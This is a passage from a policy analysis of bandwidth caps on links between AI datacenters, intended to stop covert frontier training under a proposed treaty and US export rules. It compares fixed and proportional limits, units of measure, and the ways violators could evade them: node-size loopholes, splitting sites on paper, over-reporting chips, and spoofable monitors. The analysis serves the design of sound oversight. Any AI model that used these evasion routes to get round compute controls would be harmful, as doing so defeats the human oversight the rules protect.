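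The bandwidth formula casts doubt on the second half of that. Suppose unregistered nodes with 16 H100s each are connected in a ring, and each sends 10 gigabits per second to both of its neighbors, or 20 in total. They train a dense model with a batch of 63 million tokens, the size DeepSeek-V3 used, and their chips achieve 30% of their rated speed. The links can keep up with about 790 H100s if the nodes synchronize at every step, and about 79,000, spread over nearly 5,000 nodes, if they synchronize every 100 steps. That many separate copies of a model would probably learn much less efficiently than one, but the 25-gigabit threshold would not prevent the training.

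MIRI reached a similar conclusion after a more thorough study. One of its researchers reviewed the literature on distributed training and built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger networks of small nodes, including those that split a model into pipeline stages connected over the internet. The researcher concluded that the definition had "a sort of loophole". A violator could secretly collect thousands of GPUs in nodes just under the 16-H100 limit and train over slow links. The draft already made this illegal, but if inspectors found one node, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

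The amendment kept the 25-gigabit limit and added a second limit, on the memory of each node. A cluster is now also covered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount on 16 H100s. The older Nvidia A100, in its 80-gigabyte version, has as much memory as an H100 but under a third of the speed. The original definition would have allowed an unregistered node of 50 of these A100s, with 4,000 gigabytes in total, and the new one allows 16. In data parallelism each node has to hold the whole model, and common training setups need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The largest model such a node could train therefore falls from roughly 250 billion parameters to 80 billion, unless several nodes divide the model among themselves.

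According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the violator to use five times as many nodes. These figures come from a summary of a forthcoming report and rest on extrapolation well beyond any experiment, so they deserve some caution. MIRI also expects chip-sale tracking, whistleblowers and inspections to expose an operation that needs technicians to visit tens of thousands of nodes.

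MIRI could have lowered the threshold, say to 1 gigabit per second, but that would have brought ordinary internet connections into the definition while still allowing training that communicates rarely. MIRI instead limited what a single node can hold, which was more useful. A cap on links between large sites can be lowered further before it affects ordinary connections, since no household needs a terabit per second, but the same problem arises once training methods need little enough bandwidth.

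### The export limit on chip links

The United States has also used a bandwidth threshold to decide which chips companies may sell to China. Under the Commerce Department's October 2022 export rule, a chip needed a license if it reached thresholds for both communication and processing power. The communication threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, counting all of a chip's connections in both directions except those to memory. The processing threshold was 4,800, measured as a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scored 4,992 and communicated at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

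The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chip that fell short on either one was exempt. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's processing power but a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023. It was a version of the H100 with its links cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. Its speed at AI calculations was essentially unchanged, at more than three times the processing threshold. DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

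In October 2023 the department dropped the communication threshold. A chip now needed a license if its total processing performance, the same product of speed and bits, reached 4,800, however slow its links. The department also added a measure called performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip scoring as little as 1,600 needed a license if its density was at least 5.92. The department meant this to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many smaller chips. The new rule covered both the A800 and the H800.

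This is some evidence against fixed bandwidth limits, but not strong evidence, because the analogy is imperfect. Nvidia complied by making the links slower, which is what a link cap requires, and the rule would have worked if slower links had made the chips unsuitable for large-scale training. But 400 gigabytes per second was still plenty. The department had set its threshold at the speed of the best chip then on sale, which reveals little about the speed below which training becomes impractical. Setting a cap on links between sites according to the capacity of today's fiber networks would repeat the mistake.

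The other weakness was that a chip below the bandwidth threshold was also exempt from the processing threshold. A link cap combined with a per-site compute cap would avoid this if the two applied independently, so that a site with slow links still had to stay within the compute cap.

### Revising an outdated number

The usual objection to a fixed limit is that it goes out of date, becoming either stricter or looser in effect. If developers want to train with ten times as much compute over the same period, they need about 5.6 times as much bandwidth, so an unchanged cap becomes stricter. If they learn to synchronize a hundred times less often, the bandwidth they need falls by a factor of up to a hundred, and the same cap becomes far too loose. Lawful traffic can also grow until the cap obstructs work that nobody meant to restrict.

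Defenders of a fixed limit can answer that a regulator may change the number, and most of these rules anticipated changes. Executive Order 14110 required regular updates, and the Commerce Department proposed its first change to the bandwidth figure within eleven months. Under the draft treaty, a technical body would review the definition of a covered cluster and change it as needed. Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as guesses that would need further study. Others in these debates wanted thresholds to change even more. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from a technology policy think tank, called for thresholds that evolve with AI capabilities and criticized static ones based on compute. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed "a rolling technical threshold" for chip sales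 to China.

The record supports this reply only in part. The 300-gigabit proposal was still pending when the order behind it was no longer in force, so the one formal attempt to update a bandwidth number for AI clusters failed. The export rule did change, but it took a year, during which Nvidia sold the chips that the new version later restricted. A delay that long would weaken a link cap, because a year is enough time for three 100-day training runs, and tightening the cap afterward does nothing about a model that already exists. Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, could also veto the technical body's recommendations, so a revision might depend on the two governments with the most to lose from it.

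Lowering a cap should be harder than raising it, because a lower cap takes away capacity that operators have paid for and may be using lawfully. As training methods improve, the cap would need to come down, so the regulator would have to make the harder kind of revision just when the cap was failing. It also could not go below what lawful work requires, however far the methods improved. The regulator could reduce the difficulty by setting the cap low at the start, on the assumption that developers will synchronize rarely and compress what they send. For the 10-gigawatt run, that means starting at or below about 190 gigabits per second instead of at 19 terabits per second, and accepting that some lawful uses at the largest sites will need an exemption.

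## The proportional limit

Under a proportional limit, a site with ten times the computing power may exchange ten times as much data with the outside. The rule needs a rate, r, such as 1 megabit per second for each H100-equivalent, and a count of the H100-equivalents at each site.

### Why lawful traffic grows with the site

The main argument for scaling the cap concerns inference. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for every token it reads or writes. A site whose chips achieve C operations per second can therefore handle up to C / (2 × Nₐ) tokens per second. If each token takes q bits to transmit, the site exchanges at most about

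W_inf = q × C / (2 × Nₐ)

bits per second with its users. Twice the computing power means twice the traffic. A cap that leaves every site room for inference, without giving the small ones a surplus, has to grow in the same way.

Published estimates support the principle but differ widely on the amount.

| Estimate | Accelerator | Kind of traffic | Per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | H100 | Text, tightly packed | 0.005 Mb/s |
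| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Recent GPUs | Text, two bytes per token | 0.16 Mb/s |
| Lucid Computing | GB200 | Text, with transmission overhead | about 0.6 Mb/s |
| Lucid Computing | GB200 | Mostly images | 3 to 7 Mb/s |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of about a thousand, although both assume a model with roughly 400 billion active parameters. Lucid's chips handle 20 times as many tokens per second. Its text needs nearly six times as many bits per token because the count includes encryption, formatting and retransmission. Images need about ten times as many bits per token as text. So traffic grows in proportion to the site's size, but r has to be set for particular chips and uses.

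The argument also depends on what the cap covers. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, distinguishes a datacenter's traffic with the outside world, such as users' requests, from the much heavier traffic among its own chips and storage. A training run that spans several sites sends some of that heavier traffic between them. If a rule capped only the traffic between AI sites, users' requests would not count toward it, and inference would not be a reason for the cap to grow.

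Such a rule would be easy to get around, however. A developer could send gradients to an ordinary server outside any AI site, and the server would average them and send the result back. Scher and Thiergart assume that a violator would have such a server. A cap on all traffic entering and leaving a site covers this route, but it also has to allow for user traffic.

### Traffic that does not grow with the site

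Loading a model takes the same amount of data at any site, regardless of its size, because the site needs only one copy, which it can duplicate over its own fast network. Lucid gives the example of a deployed model with 6 trillion parameters that takes up 6 terabytes. At 14 megabits per second per accelerator, a site with 100,000 accelerators could receive it in 35 seconds, while a site with 100 would need almost ten hours.

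The size of a checkpoint, a saved copy of a training run from which the developer can restart after a failure, also doesn't depend on how many chips did the training. A checkpoint of a permitted model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 6.5 terabytes, at 16 bytes per parameter. Copying one to another site every day takes an average of 600 megabits per second. At Scher and Thiergart's rate of 1 megabit per second for every 128 H100s, only a site with at least about 77,000 H100s would be allowed that much. The sizes of datasets and other stored files don't depend on the number of chips either, although a larger site may well hold more of these files.

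A proportional limit is therefore hardest on small sites. A minimum allowance for every site, as in the mixed form, would help. Scher and Thiergart suggest separate limits for incoming and outgoing data. A regulator could then be generous with incoming data and strict with outgoing data, because loading a model only brings data in, whereas training also has to send updates out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose that models first go to a server the inspectors trust, which would check them and then pass them on at full speed. Neither proposal does much to help an operator who wants to copy checkpoints out.

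### Limits on groups of chips

The published designs set limits for groups of chips inside a datacenter, not for whole sites. Together, these limits act as a proportional limit, since a datacenter with twice as many groups gets twice the total limit.

The idea goes back to *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 working paper for the research organization RAND by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. They proposed a Fixed Set, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe as a small set of chips that are tightly linked to each other but hard to network with other chips. The original purpose was export control. According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper's subtitle refers to technical solutions that could exempt chips from export classifications. The *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* also lists fixed sets and bandwidth bottlenecks among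 possible ways to make exported chips less useful for prohibited work.

Kulp and colleagues envisioned manufacturers building the restriction into their products. Scher and Thiergart moved it into the network equipment, so that a datacenter could apply it to chips it already owns, monitored by inspectors and cameras. This makes the limit easy to adjust, but also easy to remove if a country leaves the agreement. Scher and Thiergart would also enclose each pod in a metal screen that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter with the speed of a 5G phone could carry hundreds of times the permitted traffic.

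They derived their limit of 1 megabit per second for 128 H100s from the needs of data parallelism, but they also tested it against pipeline parallelism. In their example, an operator claims to be running inference on 128 pods while secretly training one very deep model across all of them. If the model passes only 5,000 values per token from one pod to the next, the link can carry 12.5 tokens per second. Even if better methods raised that rate a hundredfold, the run would be about 2,000 times slower than the training of Llama 3.1 405B.

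*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists the size of a pod and its external bandwidth as open research questions, along with how to replace a broken chip without letting the operator add extra chips.

### How Lucid Computing arrives at 14 megabits per second

Lucid Computing makes a more detailed case for a particular rate in its 2026 brief. The company sells verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It says that nobody has yet built the design or tried to break it. The calculations are in an appendix, which the brief credits to "a Claude/Fable Deep Research analysis", the output of an AI research tool. The appendix still contains a suggestion, which the company did not adopt, for improving a number in the main text.

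The calculation starts with a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs serving the 6-trillion-parameter model, which has 400 billion active parameters. At half its rated speed, the rack can process about 450,000 input tokens per second. For text, at four bytes per token, that is 1.8 megabytes per second, or 5 to 6 with a generous allowance for overhead. Images take 50 to 150 bytes per token, so a rack that mostly processes images could take in 30 to 60 megabytes per second. Output is smaller, at most about 10 megabytes per second. Lucid sets the cap at 125 megabytes per second in each direction, which is at least double the heaviest load and about 20 times what a text-only rack needs. That equals 1 gigabit per second for the rack, or about 14 megabits per second for each GPU.

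Lucid claims that this cap, combined with the rest of its design, would slow a prohibited training run by a factor of at least 350. The prohibited model in its example has 60 trillion parameters, ten times as many as the model in service. Training it takes about 480 terabytes of memory, and a rack has 30.5, so one copy fills 16 racks. The violator has to divide the layers among them in a pipeline. The slowdown then builds up as follows:

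1. Each token crosses the 15 boundaries between racks twice, once forward and once back, at about 32 kilobytes per crossing. That makes roughly 1 megabyte per token.
2. Without a cap, each rack could train on 12,000 tokens per second. That would take about 11.8 gigabytes per second, 94 times the cap.
3. Lucid's router sends each message to a random rack. Only one rack in 16 holds the layers that need the data, so 15 of every 16 messages are wasted, and the slowdown rises to about 1,500.
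4. If the violator compresses the data fourfold, the slowdown falls to about 370.

The arithmetic is sound, but much of the calculated slowdown comes from the router. With compression, the cap alone slows the run about 24-fold. An operator who could choose which racks share a router could group racks that hold the same layers, and the brief concedes that this might reduce the slowdown to about 25-fold. It recommends that auditors assign the racks at random and reshuffle them regularly.

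The appendix is also more cautious than the main text. Its summary supports a slowdown of at least 100-fold, and the estimate is 140-fold if two further unproven techniques work. These figures are inversely proportional to the cap, so a cap of 10 gigabits per second would divide them by ten.

They apply only to models too large for one rack. If each parameter takes 8 bytes, as Lucid assumes, a model of up to about 3.8 trillion parameters would fit in one rack, and a violator could then use data parallelism between racks. Random routing would probably do little to prevent that, since every rack needs the same averaged update. Lucid excludes models that fit in one rack from the threat it analyzes, but says the router and the cap would still keep them from training efficiently across several racks.

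### Measurements on four GPUs

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published measurements of real traffic at a very small scale, from a project supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI. They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a smaller mixture-of-experts model across both. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, although the caption to an earlier graph gives about 1. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions on one server, the traffic was around 10 kilobytes per second.

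This confirms that a wide gap exists, but it is weaker evidence of the gap's size. The training software divided the model's parameters between the servers and gathered them again at every step, which moves more data than exchanging gradients alone. The inference load was probably light, since the servers in a comparison of text and images received only one request every two seconds. A busy commercial service would receive far more.

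From these results they suggest a limit of 1 to 10 megabits per second between servers. But they estimate that a group of 72 recent GPUs running DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, would need about 11.5 megabits (1.4 megabytes) per second for text, which is above the top of that range. A limit that suits a server with two GPUs is too low for a group of 72, which is an argument for scaling the limit with the number of GPUs. They would let an operator negotiate a higher limit by showing that its inference needs one.

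Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their monitor, which is software on the operator's own machines, is "trivially spoofable". They also acknowledge that they tested no commercial workloads. They tested a training method that communicates rarely, but not reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, or methods that train only a small fraction of a model's parameters. Either of these untested approaches might stay under the limit.

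### From groups of chips to whole sites

A regulator could set a site limit by multiplying one of these rates by the number of accelerators at the site. The result would be much weaker than the original limit because, in data parallelism, the whole site needs only one copy of each update. Adding up Scher and Thiergart's pod caps over a site had the same effect.

Two more of the protections that accompany Lucid's rate are lost when it is applied to links between sites. The first is the need to train the model in a pipeline across the limited links. Sixteen racks hold a full copy of the 60-trillion-parameter model, so any site with more than about 1,150 GPUs can train it without a pipeline to other sites. The second is random routing, which relies on racks being interchangeable, whereas a fiber between two sites has a fixed destination.

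In the 10-gigawatt run, the average site has 161,000 GPUs, which Lucid's rate would allow to exchange about 2.2 terabits per second in each direction. A site in the ring has two neighbors, so it needs about 4.6 terabits per second in total if it synchronizes every 100 steps. Under this cap, the run would take about twice as long as without one, rather than 350 times as long.

The regulator could set a lower rate, but it would still have to leave room for lawful inference. If sites served only text, a limit of about 1.3 megabits per second per accelerator would still be double Lucid's estimate of what they need. The same run would then take about 21 times as long, nearly as slow as one average site working alone. Allowing for images therefore weakens the limit by about a factor of ten. Scher and Thiergart consider restricting most pods to text and letting others handle images under closer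 oversight, and a regulator could treat sites the same way.

Moving the limit to the edge of the site makes it cheaper to enforce, because only a few fibers leave the building. Cankaya estimates that devices to copy all the traffic at a datacenter's edge would add less than 0.01% to its cost, compared with roughly 0.2% to 1.5% for devices that monitor traffic inside it. The same reasoning should apply to devices that only limit the data rate.

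### Registering one site as several

Any limit per site gives owners a reason to care where one site ends and the next begins. Suppose an owner registers a campus of 100,000 H100-equivalents as ten sites of 10,000. Under a fixed limit of 100 gigabits per second on each site's total external traffic, the campus now gets 1 terabit per second. Under a proportional limit of 1 megabit per second per H100-equivalent, each part gets 10 gigabits per second, and the total stays at 100. With n equal parts, the totals are

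fixed: n × W  proportional: n × r × (C / n) = r × C.

A proportional limit on total traffic thus gives the owner no extra bandwidth for dividing a site on paper.

Caps on each pair of sites lack this property, even if they are proportional. If two campuses, A and B, have 100,000 H100-equivalents each and are each registered as ten sites, then 100 pairs have one site at A and the other at B, and each pair has its own allowance.

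| Cap | A to B, one site each | A to B, ten sites each |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, total per site | 100 Gb/s | 1 Tb/s |
| Proportional, total per site | 100 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s |
| Fixed, per pair | 100 Gb/s | 10 Tb/s |
| Proportional to one site, per pair | 100 Gb/s | 1 Tb/s |

If the sites at both ends are each split into n parts, a fixed cap on each pair allows n² times as much total traffic, and a proportional cap allows n times as much. To keep the total unchanged, each pair's cap would have to be proportional to the product of the two sites' sizes.

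The mixed form fails the test as well. In the earlier example, every site gets 10 gigabits per second on top of its proportional share, up to a ceiling of 50. The undivided campus gets 50 gigabits per second, while its ten parts get 20 each (10 plus 10), or 200 in total. Small sites need the fixed amount to load models, but it also makes registering many small sites worthwhile.

How much this matters depends on the connections between the parts. If the limit applied between the ten new sites, each would have to receive its own full copy of every update, and data-parallel training would go no faster than before. The owner gains if the parts keep their fast connections, either because inspectors miss them or because the rule exempts short links. To prevent this, a rule could count all chips joined by fast links as one site, much as Executive Order 14110 did within a single datacenter. A fixed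 limit needs a definition like that and inspectors who can enforce it. A proportional limit on total traffic depends less on having a good definition.

### When every site reaches the compute cap

Fixed and proportional limits give the same number when every site is as large as the law allows. If the per-site compute cap is C_max and the regulator sets r = W / C_max, a full site gets

r × C_max = W.

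If r is 1 megabit per second per H100-equivalent, a site at the compute cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents gets 100 gigabits per second under either limit. Smaller sites get less under the proportional limit, so at this r it is never looser than the fixed limit.

A developer who wants to train across sites also has good reason to fill each site with chips. Dividing the same chips among more sites shrinks each site's proportional allowance but hardly changes the bandwidth each site needs. The table shows this for the 10-gigawatt run, assuming equal sites, full overlap and synchronization every 10 steps. It uses Lucid's proportional rate, which gives each site the same allowance as the fixed limit when there are 23 sites.

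| Number of sites | GPUs at each | Proportional allowance | Run takes, proportional | Run takes, fixed at 2.2 Tb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,850,000 | 26 Tb/s | no longer | 11 times as long (2 times at one site alone) |
| 23 | 161,000 | 2.2 Tb/s | 21 times | 21 times |
| 230 | 16,100 | 0.22 Tb/s | 214 times | 21 times |

### The largest links for the largest sites

The obvious objection to a proportional limit, listed in the first row of the table, is that it gives the most bandwidth to the sites with the most chips, which can contribute most to a prohibited run. The cap would barely constrain a developer with two enormous campuses, while a university with a small cluster might wait hours for a model to load.

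The reply is that the per-site compute cap has to prevent enormous campuses. Without one, no link cap would achieve much, because the developer could put every chip at a single site and need no links. With a compute cap of 161,000 GPUs, the developer needs at least 23 sites for this run, and the proportional limit slows it as much as the fixed one does. If the developer spreads the chips over smaller sites, perhaps to attract less attention, the proportional limit slows the run more than the fixed one does.

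This seems right, but it makes the proportional limit depend on the compute cap in a way that the fixed limit does not. Suppose a government doubled the compute cap because chips had improved or the industry had lobbied for it. The 10-gigawatt run would then need only 12 sites. Under the proportional limit, each site's allowance would double and the run's slowdown would fall from 21 times to about 10, although nobody had decided to loosen the link cap. Under the fixed limit, the slowdown would stay at about 20. To keep the run as slow as before under the proportional limit, the government would have to halve r whenever it doubled the compute cap.

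## What to count at each end of a link

To apply a proportional limit, a regulator must measure the size of each site. It could use the number of accelerators, their combined operations per second, their power draw in megawatts or their total memory. The choice matters when chips differ between sites or when an operator replaces old ones. If every site had identical chips, the regulator could set r to give the same allowance in any unit.

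A per-site compute cap gives operators a reason to under-report their computing power, while a proportional link cap gives them a reason to over-report it, since a higher figure earns a larger bandwidth allowance. If both caps rely on one declaration in one unit, any nonexistent chips an operator declares to gain bandwidth also count toward the compute cap. If the compute cap uses operations per second and the link cap uses megawatts, an operator could understate the first figure and overstate the second. Even with a single declaration, an operator with hidden chips can declare a site exactly at the compute cap and receive the full bandwidth allowance.

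### Accelerators

An inspector can count accelerators and compare their serial numbers with sales records. MIRI's proposed treaty would begin with governments locating and tracking a very large share of existing AI chips, which would leave few for an operator to hide.

Deciding what counts as one accelerator is harder. A die is a single piece of silicon. A package holds one or more dies together with their memory, and buyers install it as one chip. An H100 package has one computing die, while packages in Nvidia's next two generations, Blackwell and Rubin, have two.

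Nvidia has switched between using "GPU" to mean a package and using it to mean a die. Its Blackwell rack, the GB200 NVL72, is named for its 72 packages. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive, said that "Blackwell was named wrong", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. The company would count dies from Rubin on, so it named the next rack the NVL144, although that rack also had 72 packages. In the speech transcribed in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), Huang compared 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation with 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs, counted at two per package, but also described a Blackwell rack as having 72 GPUs. By January 2026 Nvidia had renamed the Rubin rack the NVL72, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* (2026) reported.

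The meaning of the name NVL576 also changed. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) used it for a single rack of 144 packages with four dies each. *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) used it for eight racks of 72 packages each, which is four times as many packages.

Under a limit of 14 Mb/s per "GPU", a Rubin rack would therefore get either 1 or 2 Gb/s, depending on which announcement the operator cited. A rule can avoid this ambiguity by specifying packages, but manufacturers can still put more silicon into each one. A Rubin package performs about four times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so a per-package limit would allow it about a quarter as much bandwidth per unit of computing power.

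### Operations per second

A package's total speed is the same whether it is counted as one GPU or two. An inspector cannot see speed, so they would normally calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by the manufacturer's published speed. US export officials already use such figures. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, applicants for a license to export AI chips must report the total processing performance (speed times the bits in each operation) of what they ship. The February 2025 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let companies send one customer chips with a combined total processing performance of up to 26.9 million a year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s.

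Patel and colleagues point out that Nvidia's headline speeds often assume sparsity, a shortcut that works only when half the numbers in a calculation are zero. They say nobody uses it. Nvidia lists the GB200 rack at 360 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, and the newer Rubin rack at 288 without it. Without sparsity, the GB200 rack reaches 180, based on SemiAnalysis's figure for each chip, so the Rubin rack is faster.

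The number of bits per operation matters even more. A Rubin GPU performs 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per second as a GB200 GPU, but 3.5 times as many 8-bit operations. Total processing performance is a chip's highest score at any precision, so it rises 3.5-fold, from 40,000 to 140,000. Nvidia projects that Rubin will train a large mixture-of-experts model with a quarter as many GPUs. This is a vendor's projection, but it suggests that H100-equivalents measured at 16 bits understate what the new chips can contribute to training. An operator could therefore fit more training capacity under a compute cap measured at 16 bits.

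The number of chips a limit permits can depend on the unit used. MIRI's registration threshold is 16 H100s, which it also expresses as 15,840 trillion operations per second, 253,440 units of total processing performance and, since the threshold was amended, 1,280 gigabytes of memory. These limits are all equivalent for H100s. For Rubin GPUs, the limit on operations per second permits three (measured at 16 bits), the limit on total processing performance permits one and the memory limit permits four.

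Export regulators have had to replace a unit of computer performance before. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the previous measure had not kept up with computer design and equated cheap off-the-shelf systems with specialized supercomputers of greater military importance. A link cap based on operations per second would need similar updates. The regulator could publish a table giving each chip model one score per package, so that operators would report only models and quantities.

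### Megawatts and memory

Power is easier to measure, because utilities already meter it and the reading does not depend on how a chip is defined. But utility meters miss electricity that a site generates itself. Epoch AI reports that hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power supplied the first stages of two large AI datacenters, Meta's Orion and xAI's Colossus.

The rule also has to specify which megawatts count. TweakTown's *AI servers of the future* (2024) puts a GB200 rack at 132 kilowatts, while Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan works out at 196 kilowatts per rack, presumably because it includes cooling and other equipment. If operators could choose between the two definitions, they could raise a site's allowance by almost half. They could also get more bandwidth by keeping old, inefficient chips running.

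As chips improve, a limit per megawatt becomes stricter relative to computing power. That helps restrain training but may obstruct inference. Nvidia claims that Rubin can produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200. Even if the real improvement were only threefold, a site serving users would need about three times the bandwidth, with no increase in its allowance.

An inspector who knows the chip model can easily look up its memory, but memory is a poor guide to how fast a site can train models or serve users. The GB300, a revised GB200, has about 20 terabytes of memory per rack instead of 13.4, but SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* notes that its 8-bit and 16-bit speeds are unchanged. A link limit proportional to memory would still be about 50% higher for a site with GB300 racks than for one with the same number of GB200 racks.

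The measure also fails for chips with unusual designs. The Groq 3 LPU, an inference chip that Nvidia sells alongside Rubin, has only 500 megabytes of on-chip memory. A rack of 256 has 128 gigabytes, less than half as much as one Rubin GPU, but performs as many 8-bit operations per second as about 18 Rubin GPUs. A memory-based link cap would leave this rack almost no bandwidth for serving users, and the rack would barely count toward a memory-based compute cap.

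### One upgrade in different units

Suppose a 100-megawatt site has an allowance of 100 Gb/s. The operator replaces its chips with ones that do three times as many operations per watt, and the site still draws 100 megawatts. A limit per megawatt leaves the allowance at 100 Gb/s, and a limit per operation per second raises it to 300. Under a limit per chip, the allowance stays at 100 if each new chip draws as much power as an old one. If each draws twice as much, half as many fit and the allowance falls to 50, even though the site computes three times as fast.

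Real upgrades are more complicated. The table below covers an upgrade from GB200s to Rubin GPUs at a 100-megawatt site, with each limit set to allow 100 Gb/s before the upgrade. Epoch AI's plan implies about 36,700 GB200 GPUs in 100 megawatts. Nvidia says 40,000 Rubin GPUs fit, assuming a large site built to its own blueprint. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server manufacturer Supermicro, allots 5 megawatts to every 1,152 GPUs, or about 23,000 GPUs in 100 megawatts.

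| Unit of the limit | With GB200 | With Rubin, Nvidia's density | With Rubin, Supermicro's density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megawatts | 100 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s |
| GPU packages | 100 Gb/s | 109 Gb/s | 63 Gb/s |
| 16-bit operations per second | 100 Gb/s | 174 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s |
| Total processing performance | 100 Gb/s | 381 Gb/s | 220 Gb/s |
| Accelerator memory | 100 Gb/s | 169 Gb/s | 97 Gb/s |

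The three sources may count different equipment in their megawatt figures, so the differences between the last two columns are uncertain. Even so, the same upgrade could nearly quadruple the allowance or cut it by more than a third.

Total processing performance looks like the best basis for the count. It accounts for the low-precision speed that new chips increasingly rely on, export officials know it, and a compute cap could use the same figure. It also grows with a site's inference capacity, which was the main reason for a proportional limit, but that growth also loosens the cap on training. Power is more useful for checking what an operator declares. An operator who claimed 60,000 Rubin GPUs at a 100-megawatt site, for example, would have to explain how the site could power them.

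### Links between unequal sites

The two ends of a link may differ greatly in size. Suppose a developer connects a 1,000-megawatt site to a 20-megawatt one, and the limit is 1 Gb/s per megawatt. The regulator could base the allowance on the smaller end, the larger end, their sum or their geometric mean (the square root of their product). The last column shows what happens if the developer connects the large site to 50 small ones.

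| Basis | One link | Total over 50 links |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller end | 20 Gb/s | 1,000 Gb/s |
| Geometric mean | 141 Gb/s | 7,070 Gb/s |
| Larger end | 1,000 Gb/s | 50,000 Gb/s |
| Sum of both ends | 1,020 Gb/s | 51,000 Gb/s |

With only one small site, the choice hardly affects training. The small site adds 2% to the computing power, so a run that takes 100 days at the large site alone would take 98 with both. A generous allowance could do harm when there are many small sites, because 50 of them add as much computing power as the large one has and could halve the length of the run.

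A small site must exchange a full gradient like any other. If the 51 sites train the model from the 10-gigawatt example with the same batch size and synchronize every 100 steps, each link needs about 480 Gb/s. A limit based on the larger end or the sum would not slow this run. With the geometric mean, the run would take 3.4 times as long as at full speed, and with the smaller end it would take 24 times as long. Under either of those limits, the developer would finish sooner by using the large site alone, which takes twice as long as the full-speed run.

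If the sites could synchronize every 1,000 steps without losing much training quality, each link would need only 48 Gb/s. The geometric-mean rule would then let the joint run proceed at full speed. The smaller-end rule would still make the run take 2.4 times as long, so the developer would gain nothing from the small sites.

A link between two sites can add at most the smaller site's computing power to a run, since the developer could use the larger site without the link. Counting the computing power at the smaller end therefore matches the risk best.

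Even this rule, if applied separately to each pair of sites, would let an owner gain by registering one campus as several sites. A proportional cap on each site's total traffic would not. It would also make a separate rule for unequal ends unnecessary, because traffic between two sites counts toward both totals and so cannot exceed the smaller of the two caps. The exception is a storage center or an ordinary server with no accelerators, whose allowance would be zero. The regulator would have to count traffic with such a site only at the AI site's end.

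### Construction, idle chips and mixed sites

Developers often build large campuses in phases. At the time of Epoch AI's analysis, OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had 240 megawatts and was due to reach 1,200. An allowance based on planned capacity would give it 1,200 Gb/s from the start, five times the intended rate per megawatt. A developer could also gain bandwidth by announcing a campus and never finishing it. It would be safer to raise the allowance after inspectors have counted the chips in each new phase. The operator could still lay all the fiber at once and add equipment at each end as the allowance grew.

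Idle chips should count toward the compute cap, because the operator can switch them on at any time. The US export rules' definition of a supercomputer, quoted in KPMG (2022), likewise refers to a system's "maximum theoretical compute capacity". For the link allowance, only chips in service should count. Otherwise an operator with room under the compute cap could raise its link allowance by filling a hall with obsolete GPUs and never turning them on. A single declaration can cover both limits if it lists every chip and marks those in service. Inspectors can then compare the chips marked in service with the site's power use.

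Some sites also run ordinary cloud services. Suppose a campus has 100 megawatts of accelerators and 400 megawatts of other servers, and the limit is 1 Gb/s per megawatt. Counting the whole campus would allow it 500 Gb/s. Counting only the accelerators would allow the intended 100 Gb/s, but traffic from video, backups and business software could easily exceed that. The operator would then have to put the accelerators on a separate network with its own capped exit, and inspectors would have to check inside the buildings for hidden connections between the two networks.

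Accelerators may switch between training and inference from one hour to the next. Epoch AI notes that training draws power fairly predictably, while inference and research fluctuate far more. Power records might therefore help inspectors decide where to look, but they would be weak evidence because an operator could vary the load on purpose. Counting every accelerator in service the same way would avoid the need to tell the two uses apart, which a rule that gave inference chips a larger allowance would depend on.

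## Whether the limit should vary with distance and delay

Distance barely hinders data parallelism, the method a developer would most likely use between sites. This weakens the case for a cap that treats a 10-km link differently from a 1,000-km one.

### Delay and bandwidth

Delay is separate from bandwidth. A developer can add bandwidth by putting more fibers into service, but a signal still takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometer. The time needed to send D bits over d kilometers at a rate of W is roughly

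T = (5 microseconds × d) + D / W.

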